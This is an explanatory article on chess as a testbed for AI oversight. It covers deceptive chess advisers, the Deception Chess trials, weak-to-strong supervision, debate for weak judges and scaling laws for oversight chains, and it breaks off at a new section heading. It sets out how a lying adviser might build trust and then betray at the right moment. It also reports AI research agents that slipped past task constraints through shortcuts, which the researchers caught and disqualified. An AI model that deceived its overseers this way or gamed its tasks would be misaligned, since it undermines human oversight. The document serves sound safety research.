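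Choosing between engines is easier. Suppose two engines each err in 2% of positions, independently. Exactly one of them errs in about 3.9% of positions. Someone who picks the right engine in 70% of those cases lowers the error rate to about 1.2%, and any accuracy above 50% brings it below 2%.

If one engine errs in only 0.5% of positions and the other in 2%, the stronger one is right in about 80% of the cases where exactly one errs. A person who picks the right engine in 70% of those cases would do better by always following the stronger one. This fits Nickel's observation that comparing engines became less important between 2007 and 2010, when Rybka dominated the others. Real engines also make many of the same mistakes, so comparing them helps less than these figures suggest.

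### How much a few engine moves are worth

Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, measured the effect of very limited engine help to find out how much a cheater could gain without being noticed.

Two copies of Stockfish, both limited to an Elo rating of 1500, played each other. A third copy, rated 3190 and stronger than any human, could choose a few of White's moves. Keren averaged each score over a million games, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Without help, White scored about 0.51.

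| Moves of help allowed | At random moments | When the gain passes a threshold | Comparing now with later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | not tested |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | not tested |
| 5 | 0.585 | not tested | not tested |

In the threshold method, the helper simulates what the weak player is likely to do and steps in if its own move would raise White's expected score by enough to meet a set threshold. With one move of help available, the best threshold was about 0.2 points.

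The last method also considers whether to save the help for later. It steps in only if

U(s) ≥ V(s) + θ

where U(s) is the estimated gain in the final result from helping in position s, V(s) is the expected gain from waiting for the best later opportunity, and θ is a small margin that Keren tuned by trial. A program learned to estimate V from 100,000 recorded games. Under this rule, one move of help is worth about 140 Elo points and two are worth about 255.

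Most of the benefit comes from timing. One well-timed move helped more than five strong moves at random moments, and a single strong move at a random moment had no noticeable benefit.

People would gain less, because they are worse at winning good positions. When White's expected score on move 30 was 0.75, the 1500-rated engine then averaged 0.81, but people with about the same rating averaged 0.64. From comparisons like this, Keren estimates that one well-timed move would bring a person's score to about 0.63.

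These figures also matter for designing an engine to help a weaker partner. Keren's better method considers the partner in deciding when to help, because it estimates the result assuming weak play for the rest of the game. But the move itself is still the one a very strong player would choose. An engine for a 1500-rated person might do better to recommend a slightly inferior move that leads to a position the person knows how to win.

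Oversight reverses these roles. Keren's helper is valuable because it is far stronger than the player and can detect when a mistake is coming. A human supervisor usually sees less than the system, and has to decide when to step in without that knowledge.

Letting the 1500-rated player decide when to ask for its one move of help would measure how much of that knowledge a weak player has. A score near 0.51 would mean that it can barely tell when it is about to go wrong, and a score near 0.71 would mean that it can tell almost as well as the strong engine. In a version closer to oversight, the strong engine would play the game and the weak one could replace a limited number of its moves, though the best policy would usually be to replace none.

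### Overrides in solved positions

A tablebase makes it easy to count the harm a person does by overriding an engine. If the engine plays from the table, none of its moves worsens the result under perfect play, so an override can at best leave that result unchanged. In a tournament, the opponent may fail to punish a bad override, but a researcher can still identify it by looking up the move in the tablebase.

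Researchers could show people correct moves in seven-piece endings, without telling them that the moves are correct, and let them play a different move if they prefer. The share of positions they spoil is f × h in the formula above. Researchers could then mix in real engine errors, such as Leela's in four-piece endings, to measure d × r. These two numbers give the engine error rate below which the team would do better without the person.

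People who see a bad move every few positions will become suspicious and override the engine more often than they would if it erred once in 10,000 moves, so f should be measured in a session where the engine makes almost no errors.

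## Chess advisers who may be lying

The engines in centaur chess made mistakes, but nobody had built them to mislead their partners. An adviser built to make its partner lose would recommend the mistakes the partner was least likely to notice.

In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed deliberately building chess advisers that may lie. An *oracle* is an AI system that can only exchange messages with people, so it affects the world only through what they do with its answers. People would have to decide which answers to act on. Chess programs already play far better than people do, so the researchers thought chess could serve as a small model of this decision.

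### The proposal

A player starts a game with one adviser, which is much stronger than either player. The adviser is randomly assigned the goal of making the player win or making the player lose. The player knows the odds but not which goal the adviser has, and the odds are bad enough that always ignoring the advice would be better than always following it. To benefit from the adviser, the player has to tell good advice from bad.

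Miller and colleagues suggested training four programs with AlphaZero's method: the player, the opponent, an honest adviser and a dishonest one. Before each move, the adviser would send a message containing one move, several moves, or moves with reasons. Once the advisers were trained, people could take over the player's role.

The player and the opponent should be equally strong without advice, so that any difference in results comes from the adviser. Using two copies of one program wouldn't guarantee this, because training with advisers would probably also change how well the player does alone. The researchers would test both without advice and adjust the computing power each one gets until they were level. The opponent would train without advisers, because people will mostly ask a real oracle about the natural world, which doesn't adapt to their having an adviser.

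Miller and colleagues mainly wanted to measure how high the chance that an adviser is honest must be before the player starts to listen. A threshold of 40% would be worse for oversight than one of 20%. They also wanted to know what happens when the skill gap grows, messages get longer, or the player can ask questions.

Sometimes a player should follow advice they cannot judge. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors and the adviser knows which. An adviser who is honest only 15% of the time is still worth following, because a random guess succeeds only 10% of the time. Similarly, a chess player in a hopeless position has little to lose by following advice. To exclude such cases, the researchers would track how likely the player thinks a win is, or switch to a version of Go where the margin of victory counts, so that the player nearly always has something left to lose.

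### Why an honest adviser may hold back its best move

The player's suspicion also hurts an honest adviser, because good advice is useless if the player rejects it. The expected effect of a recommendation is the chance that the player accepts the move multiplied by the change in their expected score if they play it. The figures below are invented, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

| Recommended move | Effect if played | Chance the player accepts it | Expected effect |
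|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong, but looks strange | +0.15 | 30% | +0.045 |
| Good, and looks good | +0.08 | 80% | +0.064 |
| Obvious blunder | −0.50 | 2% | −0.010 |
| Bad, but looks good | −0.15 | 60% | −0.090 |

With these figures, an honest adviser should recommend the good move that looks good, although the strange one is stronger. A dishonest adviser should recommend the bad move that looks good. If p is the chance that the adviser is honest, listening pays when

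p × 0.064 > (1 − p) × 0.090

which means when p is above 58%. A better judge, who accepted the bad move only 20% of the time, could afford to listen whenever p was above 32%.

Miller and colleagues note that perfect endgame play can look strange or even weak to people. An honest adviser therefore has to know what people find convincing, which a program can't learn by playing against itself. Explaining the move may not help much, because a dishonest adviser can say anything an honest one can.

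*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) trains strong chess programs to win even when a much weaker partner may take over at any moment. This discourages moves that only an engine could follow up. An honest adviser trained this way would probably be easier to believe, but a dishonest one could also learn which moves a weak player finds easy to follow up.

A dishonest adviser also has to choose when to lie. If the opponent fails to punish the bad move and the player then sees what was wrong with it, the adviser loses its influence for the rest of the game. If it recommends too many strong moves first, the player may reach a position they can win without help. But one successful lie could be enough. In Keren's simulations, a single well-timed engine move raised a weak player's average score by up to 0.2 points, and a well-timed bad move could plausibly lower it by as much.

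### Two games of Deception Chess

Three years later, members of the forum LessWrong tried a small version with human advisers. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game. The player, Alex, was rated very roughly 800 to 900, and the three advisers were around 1500 to 1600. Zane advised honestly, while Aphyer and Adam tried to make Alex lose. The opponent was a chess.com bot that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. The four discussed the moves in a chat for about two and a half hours.

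Alex won but misjudged the advisers. Near the end, Adam admitted to lying. That left two advisers who could be the honest one, and Alex thought there was a 70% chance it was Aphyer.

Aphyer had earned some of that trust by accident. On move 21, Zane, who was advising honestly, recommended moving the queen to the middle of the board. Aphyer privately agreed that this was the best move, but warned that the queen might get trapped and suggested that Zane was plotting. Alex played a quieter queen move instead. An engine later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so the warning Aphyer made up had saved Alex from a mistake.

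Zane had also failed to stop a real deception four moves earlier. Adam suggested a pawn advance that was White's first big mistake. Zane looked at two replies, thought White was fine after both, and missed the one Black played.

On move 30, Zane recommended a pawn move that gave up material for a won ending. The move was right but looked suspicious, and Alex played something else and still won. Zane wondered afterwards whether an honest adviser should avoid suggesting such moves, the problem Miller and colleagues had predicted. One reader proposed that the adviser could admit that the best move looks suspicious and recommend a safer one. That might work, but a liar could say the same thing to steer the player away from the best move.

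Aphyer planned to be almost entirely honest, build trust and betray Alex late in the game, but the bot collapsed before Aphyer had the chance. Until the first lie, a player can't detect this strategy from the quality of the advice, because the liar recommends the same moves as an honest adviser.

Alex tried to judge moves rather than people, and took it as a strong sign when all three advisers agreed. This was sensible because one of the three had to be honest. Alex reports in *Deception Chess* that judging moves was much easier than finding them, and that the advisers suggested many moves Alex could recognise as good but would not have found. This is encouraging for oversight, but the advisers were only moderately stronger players than Alex.

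The player in the second game was a beginner called Max, who had three advisers rated about 1900 on chess.com. Max wasn't comfortable with chess notation and twice seems to have played a different move from the one the advisers meant. On move 22, with time running out, a dishonest adviser called Blake suggested capturing a rook. The honest adviser insisted this was a horrible blunder. Max took the rook, lost his queen on the next move, and was checkmated twelve moves later.

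Afterwards Max said he was sure Blake had been lying. He hadn't realised there were two liars, but when Zane told him, he identified the other one with 90% confidence. So Max judged the advisers better than Alex had, but he still lost. He may have been sure about Blake only because of the blunder, and by then it was too late to matter.

Readers disagreed about whether confusion over the notation belonged in the experiment. One argued that it did, because people who take advice from AI systems will also misunderstand basic things, and honest advisers have to prevent that. Zane replied that the confusion was unintended and a poor match for the real problem. Another reader thought a beginner who keeps misreading the notation would lose even if every adviser were honest. If so, the game can't show how much harm the lying did.

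### Written debates

Richard Willis tried a quicker format in *AI debate* (2023). Willis wrote the arguments of two pretend AI advisers about a single position and asked readers which move they would play. The puzzles were meant for players rated below about 1500 on the international scale.

In one debate with a fixed text, one adviser wanted Black to offer an exchange of queens by moving the queen to c5, and the other wanted Black to take White's queen at once. All three readers who gave detailed answers chose to take the queen. Willis then revealed that moving to c5 was slightly stronger. One of the three, who had a US rating of 2100, had called the honest adviser's case against taking the queen total nonsense, though it was what Willis actually believed about the position.

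A reader rated about 1450 began by trusting the honest adviser, because the other one called a pawn vulnerable when taking it looked dangerous. But the honest adviser defended its move with a line of more than a dozen half-moves. The reader couldn't check it, wondered why White didn't take an undefended knight, and switched to trusting the other adviser. An engine later showed that taking the knight would have allowed mate in two. It also showed that the honest adviser had missed the best continuation, which the reader had found, and this mistake had started the reader's doubts.

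In the other debate, readers could question the advisers, at least one of whom was lying. Each adviser answered only the questions put to it and did not reply to the other. The honest adviser told White to protect a pawn by moving the h-pawn one square. The dishonest one said to move it two squares immediately, before a tactical opportunity disappeared.

One reader questioned both advisers at length and bluffed that they trusted neither and would choose between two moves of their own. Both advisers gave roughly accurate answers about those moves, so the bluff didn't reveal who was lying. The reader then followed the dishonest adviser with 75% confidence. The engine rated the honest adviser's move at +2 pawns for White and the dishonest adviser's at −2. The reader's own two moves were both level, so the reader would have done better to ignore the advisers and play either one.

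The reader asked mostly about a knight move that Black might play, and accepted the false claim that a pawn capture was bad for Black. They said they would never have found the refutation in a real game. Willis pointed out that asking the honest adviser about the capture would have revealed the disagreement. That would have shown the reader where to look, though not who was right.

Readers mainly complained that the lines were too long to verify. The 1450-rated reader could no longer spot hidden traps after about three moves. A reader rated 1900 on chess.com also couldn't follow the main line in their head, and doubted that the position depended on a single line. One reader checked the honest adviser's argument first, was then too tired to examine the other one as closely, and suspected that checking them in the opposite order might have reversed the verdict.

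Shorter arguments wouldn't necessarily help. As Willis observed, a position's value depends on specific sequences of moves, and both sides can argue equally well from general principles. In Max's game, too, the advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two and fell back on general strategy.

### What the trials could not settle

These trials are anecdotal. Zane never organised a third game, and one win in two games is compatible with any success rate from about 1% to 99%. The opponents also affected the results. Alex's bot gave away material for nothing, and an opponent that punished mistakes might have changed the outcome.

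The skill gap in Alex's game was large by ordinary standards, since a player rated 700 points higher would expect to score about 0.98 per game. But the advisers still made amateur mistakes, and Zane thought Alex might not have succeeded if the gap had been as wide as that between a beginner and a world champion. Human advisers also have little experience of lying in this setting, and Aphyer thought the deception had been too clumsy to be much evidence about a superhuman AI.

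Giving the advisers engines would widen the gap. If only the liars had an engine, they would probably win easily, but if every adviser had one, the honest adviser might benefit more than the liars, because ordinary engines find good moves but don't explain how to defend bad ones. Invented details are also easier to catch in a contradiction than true ones.

A subtler objection is that strong advisers can play the position out. Suppose one adviser claims that a move wins and the other claims that it only draws. The first plays White, the second plays Black, and the judge watches. If both play perfectly, the truthful adviser gets the result it claimed, and the judge only has to recognise checkmate or a draw. Zane ruled out test games because, although they are a good way to settle a chess argument, they are a poor model of advice on an irreversible decision.

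One LessWrong commenter suggested having the player choose a single move in a position where the best move is unclear to weak players but strong players agree on it. This would be faster and less noisy than a whole game. It would also stop the player from learning who is honest by seeing how earlier advice turned out, which the commenter thought was a somewhat unrepresentative advantage for the player to have. The commenter also raised the objection about playing the position out.

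Another commenter wanted to start without any deception. A player would get advice from two engines of different strengths, without knowing which was which. The experimenters would compare the player's rating in these games with their ratings when advised by each engine alone. The closer it was to the rating with the stronger engine, the better the player was at telling the two apart. The commenter wondered whether people would tend to side with the weaker engine because its reasoning is closer to their own. Players who can't tell a 2700 engine from a 3300 one when both are honest have little chance of catching a 3300 engine in a lie.

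### Advice experiments since 2023

No one appears to have published an experiment with a deceptive chess adviser in 2025 or 2026. Ciancarini and Pareschi found comparatively little recent chess research on explanation.

Some recent studies test how players respond to honest advice. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* describes an experiment in which about 300 players from 55 countries received reliable help from an AI system. The researchers wanted to know how naming a move differs from only warning the player to look carefully. Yang's *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess* studies how trust in an AI partner changes during a game in which one partner picks the piece and the other decides where it goes.

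People may also reject advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. Lancaster University's *Why don't we listen to experts?* reports that most players stuck to their initial ideas when Renaud Foucart and Maya Jalloul tested them at tournaments in Lebanon. Weaker players lost the most by ignoring experts. A stubborn player would look good at resisting a liar, so an experiment on deception has to measure how often the same player accepts honest advice. Miller and colleagues planned to make players commit to a move before hearing the adviser, which would show when advice changed a decision but might make players more attached to their own choice.

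Human advisers are no longer necessary. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) presents QUEEN, which connects a Leela network to a small language model so the language model can use what the network has learned about a position. QUEEN recommends a move, gives the line it expects, and explains both in ordinary prose.

The model learned to explain positions better over repeated rounds. In each round, it wrote an explanation of a position, analysed the positions after its most promising moves, and combined these analyses into a better explanation of the original position. It then trained on the improved explanations before the next round. After seven rounds, its estimated rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's online blitz rating of 2730.

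Bhaskar and colleagues judged the explanations by the strength of the moves, performance on tactical puzzles, and other language models' ratings of how coherent the text was. These methods don't test whether a person can use an explanation to catch a bad move. A coherent explanation would help a dishonest adviser make a bad move look good.

### An experiment with known answers

Solved positions would remove most of the weaknesses of the 2023 trials. The experiment below is an illustration that nobody has run:

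1. Choose several hundred positions with at most seven pieces in which exactly one legal move keeps the value. Use a table that accounts for the fifty-move rule.
2. For each position, pick a decoy: the value-losing move that players of the judge's strength are most likely to choose, as predicted by a program such as Maia.
3. Show the judge both moves in random order and ask which one keeps the value.
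4. In one condition, the judge decides alone. In another, one adviser argues for one of the moves, and is honest half the time. In the last, two advisers argue for opposite moves.
5. Rotate the positions so that each appears equally often in every condition, and don't tell the judges how they did until the end.

The decoy has to be tempting, or advisers would have almost nothing to add. According to the formula that fits online amateurs, a good move is about 15 times as likely to be played as a typical bad one, so judges choosing between the right move and a random bad one might be right 94% of the time without advice.

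Both advisers would have the tablebase, so the honest one, unlike Zane, would never recommend a bad move by mistake, and the dishonest one would know exactly what it had to hide. A language model could write the arguments for whichever move the experiment assigned to it. The researcher could stop the advisers from playing the position out by limiting them to lines of six half-moves and choosing positions where the win takes at least twenty moves.

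Even with this limit, the dishonest adviser's argument contains an error that the judge could find. Suppose the decoy turns a win into a draw and the dishonest adviser presents a line that appears to win. By the definition of minimax value, either the opponent makes a value-losing move in that line, or the final position isn't won. An opposing adviser can point to the exact place. The judge then has to assess one reply or one final position instead of the whole argument, though that may be just as hard. A dishonest adviser working alone would never point out the error. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises studies outside chess in which judges were less accurate with one adviser who was wrong half the time than with two opposed advisers.

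When a lone adviser is honest half the time, its choice of move carries no information. Any improvement over judging alone must therefore come from the argument. The researcher should still report honest and dishonest advice separately, because very different judges can have similar overall scores. Here are three imaginary judges who would all be right 60% of the time without advice:

| Judge | Correct with honest advice | Correct with dishonest advice | Overall, if 50% of advice is honest | Overall, if 90% is honest |
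|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 100% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Always ignores | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Follows selectively | 90% | 50% | 70% | 86% |

The selective judge gains by listening whenever the adviser has more than a 25% chance of being honest, which is the threshold Miller and colleagues wanted to find. Above 83%, the same judge would do better to follow every recommendation. These figures assume that the judge behaves the same way however likely the adviser is to be honest, which a researcher would have to check by varying that likelihood.

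The necessary number of judgments depends on how small a difference the researcher wants to detect. To tell an accuracy of p₁ from an accuracy of p₂, each condition needs about

n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p̄ is the average of the two. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 60% and 70%, n is 356, or 1,068 judgments for all three conditions. Thirty-six people could provide them by judging 30 positions each. Telling 60% from 80% would take only 82 judgments per condition, but telling 60% from 65% would take 1,469.

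The formula is for independent judgments, and these aren't quite independent. One deceptive position could fool nearly everyone, so 356 judgments of ten positions would mostly reflect those ten positions. Comparing honest with dishonest advice also splits the single-adviser condition in half, so detecting a difference of the same size within that condition would take 712 judgments.

Each dishonest adviser in this design has only one chance to lie, so the results wouldn't cover Aphyer's plan of building trust first. A longer version could keep the same adviser for 20 positions and let a dishonest one give correct advice until it chose to lie. The judge would learn the right answer after each position, and the researcher could compare early lies with late ones to see how much the earlier honesty had increased the judge's trust.

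## Weak models supervising strong ones, in chess and outside it

A judge's verdict usually affects one move. Developers also train AI systems on verdicts, so a supervisor's mistakes can affect every answer the system gives afterwards. A system stronger than its supervisor might learn to repeat those mistakes, or it might work out what the supervisor was trying to teach and do better.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested which of these happens. They ran the same experiment on chess puzzles, language tasks and chatbot replies, so we can ask how far a result from chess applies to the other two.

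### The 2023 experiment

The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, used versions of GPT-4 of very different sizes. The largest had taken about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. For each task, they did the following:

1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor answer new questions, and train a larger model, the student, on those answers, mistakes included.
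3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling.
4. Compare all three on fresh questions.

They summarised the result as the *performance gap recovered*, the share of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling that weak supervision closes:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor answers 40% of questions correctly, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 50%. Then the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 10/40, or 0.25. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as it would have if trained on the correct answers scores 1. PGR doesn't show how large the gap was, so a student that reaches 78.5% with a 78% supervisor and an 80% ceiling also scores 0.25.

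In the chess task, a model received the moves of a game up to the puzzle position and had to write the next move. The supervisor learned from 50,000 puzzles, the student learned from the supervisor's answers to another 50,000, and 5,000 more served as the test set. The language tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as common sense and ethics. In *reward modelling*, the third task, a model predicts which of two chatbot replies people will prefer, and developers use its predictions to train the chatbot.

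| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGR with very weak supervisors | above 0.2 | near 0 | about 0.1 |
| PGR in favourable cases | often above 0.5 | above 0.4 | rarely above 0.2 |
| Effect of a larger student | PGR rises | PGR falls | little recovery at any size |
| Effect of intermediate models | slight gain | large gain | no gain |

The chess results suggest that supervision gets harder as the student pulls ahead, while the language tasks suggest the opposite. Neither result would have led us to expect reward modelling to go as poorly as it did. The results differed this much even though all three came from the same laboratory, models and basic method, so we should be cautious about applying a recovery rate from chess to anything else.

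Burns and colleagues leave open why reward modelling did so much worse than the language tasks. For chess, one likely reason is that a puzzle has dozens of possible answers. Guessing is right half the time on a balanced yes-or-no question but nearly always wrong on a chess move, so a very weak chess supervisor gives the student little to learn from.

The last row of the table refers to training in stages. A small model supervises a slightly larger one, which then supervises an even larger one, with new puzzles at each stage. This suits chess because recovery was good across small gaps and poor across large ones. Large gaps did little harm on the language tasks, so there was less to gain from splitting them up.

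A different method worked well on the language tasks. The researchers rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the supervisor disagreed. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Part of the method assumes there are only a few possible answers, so it doesn't carry over directly to choosing a chess move.

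### When weak supervision does harm

PGR compares the student with its supervisor, so it can look good even when training made the student worse. Suppose a supervisor solves 10% of puzzles and a strong model solves 40% without extra training. If training on the supervisor's answers lowers the strong model to 35%, and the ceiling is 60%, PGR is 0.5. Something like this happened in chess, where some strong students of much weaker supervisors did worse than the same models with no puzzle training.

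Burns and colleagues also tried supervisors who are always right but can only handle easy problems. They trained models on the correct answers to easy puzzles, with difficulty cutoffs from 800 to 1300 on the puzzle site's Elo scale, and tested them on puzzles rated above 2000. The models improved on the full test set, but on the hard puzzles they did no better than untrained models and sometimes slightly worse.

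This is discouraging for a plan in which people check the easy cases and hope the system generalizes to the hard ones. However, the ratings measure difficulty for people, and a puzzle that people find easy can be hard for a language model.

The experiment used Lichess puzzles and accepted only the site's best move as correct, so a student that found a different winning move got no credit. Repeating the experiment on seven-piece endings, with tablebase values as the answer key, would remove this problem and let researchers count how many of the supervisor's value-losing moves the student had learned to repeat.

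### Later results on chess puzzles

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) ran a similar test on Lichess puzzles with two open model families, OLMo2 and Qwen3. They also tried giving the student only the supervisor's most reliable answers. To choose these, they trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activity whether its answer was right.

They measure recovery from the untrained student's score. The table uses their scores but measures recovery from the supervisor's score, as Burns and colleagues did. "Random" means randomly chosen weak answers, and "selected" means the small network's most confident answers.

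| Supervisor and its score | Student | Random | Selected | Correct answers | PGR, random | PGR, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, 28.5% | OLMo2-7B | 37.0% | 41.2% | 52.9% | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| OLMo2-1B, 28.5% | OLMo2-13B | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 6.9% | Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1% | 25.4% | 23.0% | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 6.9% | Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 35.4% | 36.3% | 0.68 | 0.97 |
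| Qwen3-0.6B, 6.9% | Qwen3-8B | 33.7% | 38.0% | 37.0% | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 6.9% | Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% | 0.95 | 1.13 |

Recovery doesn't fall steadily with student size in either family. That differs from the 2023 result but doesn't refute it, because these models cover a far narrower range of sizes.

In the Qwen rows, the supervisor solved about 7% of the puzzles, yet a student trained on its answers solved 38%. Before training, all the models scored zero in this set-up. The students probably learned mainly what form an answer should take, and then used chess knowledge they already had. If so, even a very inaccurate supervisor can bring out an ability that is easy to elicit, but this is little evidence about abilities that are harder to elicit.

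About 95% of the answers that selection kept from the Qwen supervisor were right, though it favoured easier puzzles. But the small network was trained on puzzles from the same site whose answers were known. People supervising a system on problems that nobody can solve would have to train such a network on easier problems and hope it still worked on the harder ones.

Three of the selected students did better than students trained on the answer key, partly because the key was incomplete. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that Stockfish often rated the selected moves counted as wrong under the key above the official answers. They report that two-thirds of the moves in this comparison led to mate. When they replaced these moves with the official answers, all four of the larger Qwen students scored slightly lower. The "ceiling" is therefore only the score of a student trained on this particular key.

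Training in stages helped again. It raised the largest Qwen student from 38.1% to 39.1% with random answers, and from 44.1% to 48.2% with selected ones.

### How well language models play chess

Whether a language model can stand in for a human judge in chess experiments depends on how much chess it knows. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests this with 100 new positions, each with a single best move according to Stockfish. In December 2025 the best model solved fewer than 40%. Five human players rated 1700 to 2400 solved 40% to 75% of the samples they tried. These samples had only 20 puzzles each, which explains why a player rated 2265 scored only slightly higher (50%) than one rated 1700 (47%). Epoch AI released a second version in October 2026, and newer models have since replaced those tested at launch.

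This ability depends on how familiar the position is, which an average score doesn't show. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that language models played decently in positions like those they had probably seen in training. In unfamiliar positions, base models chose moves almost at random and made many more illegal ones. This is a problem for the experiments proposed in earlier sections, because random seven-piece endings rarely appear in books or recorded games. A model that plays passable openings could be useless as a judge of these endings.

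Newer models have some general chess knowledge. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) used Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and two other models to propose patterns that might distinguish good positions from bad ones. The researchers combined ten patterns at a time into a simple scoring formula and used it to pick between Stockfish's best line and a worse one. Formulas built from more widely applicable sets of patterns agreed with Stockfish more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

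Still, proposing useful patterns is easier than judging a particular move. Without an engine, GPT-5.4 was no better than chance at spotting bad moves, while QUEEN, a small language model connected to a Leela network, played at about grandmaster level. Since a language model can have almost any strength at chess, a researcher who uses one as a judge needs to test that exact model, with the same tools, on the kind of positions it will judge.

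### Weak supervision with AI researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues returned to the problem of predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, using a small Qwen model to supervise a larger one. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days.

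Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also did well on new tasks, recovering 0.94 of the performance gap on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. Applying one of the agents' best methods to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave an improvement of half a point, which was within the noise.

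A PGR of 0.97 suggests that a weak supervisor can sometimes bring out nearly all of a strong model's ability. But the agents could send predictions to a server that held the right answers and get a score back as often as they liked, so the answers guided their search for a method even though the agents never saw them. The disappointing production result suggests that the method was partly fitted to those models and that data.

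The agents also looked for ways around the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually correct, and told the strong model to choose it without using the supervisor. On coding, an agent ran the programs to see which ones worked. The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the results. On a task where nobody knows the answers, there would be no score to guide the search, and such tricks would be harder to tell from real success.

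### Critics as a source of training labels

A supervisor might judge more accurately with help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic helps a weak judge decide if a stronger model's answer is correct. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles with answers a computer could check.

In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a strong model gave an answer and argued for it. In the debate condition, a critic with no assigned side also read the answer and said whether it agreed. The researchers scored judges by averaging their accuracy on right answers and their accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge who approved everything would score badly.

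| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Gain from debate, in points | Correct debate verdicts that the judge had checked itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 53% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% |

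Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as something to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Because the better critic and the checking judge were missing from the same two pairings, the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points.

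Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers. This is the more useful improvement for training, because rewarding a system for wrong answers teaches it to produce more of them.

Further rounds of argument added almost nothing. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A single independent critique takes much less work, and it would also have spared readers of the informal chess debates the long lines they complained about.

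Elasky and colleagues did not train a model on the judges' verdicts, so they have not shown that doing so would improve training. They also did not test open-ended tasks such as writing or research planning. Because their critics were free to agree, the results apply to critics who make mistakes but not to those who lie.

### Overseers in a chain

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They treated oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent trying to get past it, and gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. The guard wins with probability

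p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G is the guard's rating in its role and H is the opponent's.

They first tried the idea on a solved game. Two players count upwards, adding between one and four each turn, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1, then 6, 11, 16 and 21. The researchers asked language models to write programs that play this game. The weakest models did badly. Results improved with general ability, then levelled off once models had found the winning strategy.

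The main calculation estimated the chance of success for a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The chain succeeds only if every step does. With a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first and final models, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate and 13.5% for Mafia, a party game in which villagers try to work out which player is secretly killing them. Both figures fall as the final model gets stronger.

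The debate figure of 51.7% is barely better than chance if the chain has only one step, since a judge choosing between two sides can be right half the time by tossing a coin. With two equally difficult steps, the judge would have to be right about 72% of the time at each to reach 51.7%. Both estimates also come from lines fitted to separate games, and nobody ran a chain from beginning to end.

The formula explains when adding steps is worthwhile. The table below is for a total gap of 400 points, assuming each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role.

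| Steps | Success if equally able guards and opponents are evenly matched | Success if the game gives guards a 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

More steps help only if the task favours the overseer to begin with, and even then only up to a point. This seems to conflict with the chess puzzles, where training in stages clearly helped, but the two cases treat failure differently. If one model in a chain of puzzle solvers learns some wrong moves, the next one gets somewhat worse training. In the calculation by Engels and colleagues, a single failed step counts as failure of the whole chain, which is the right assumption if an untrustworthy model could approve its successors.

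### Judges who know the system is usually right

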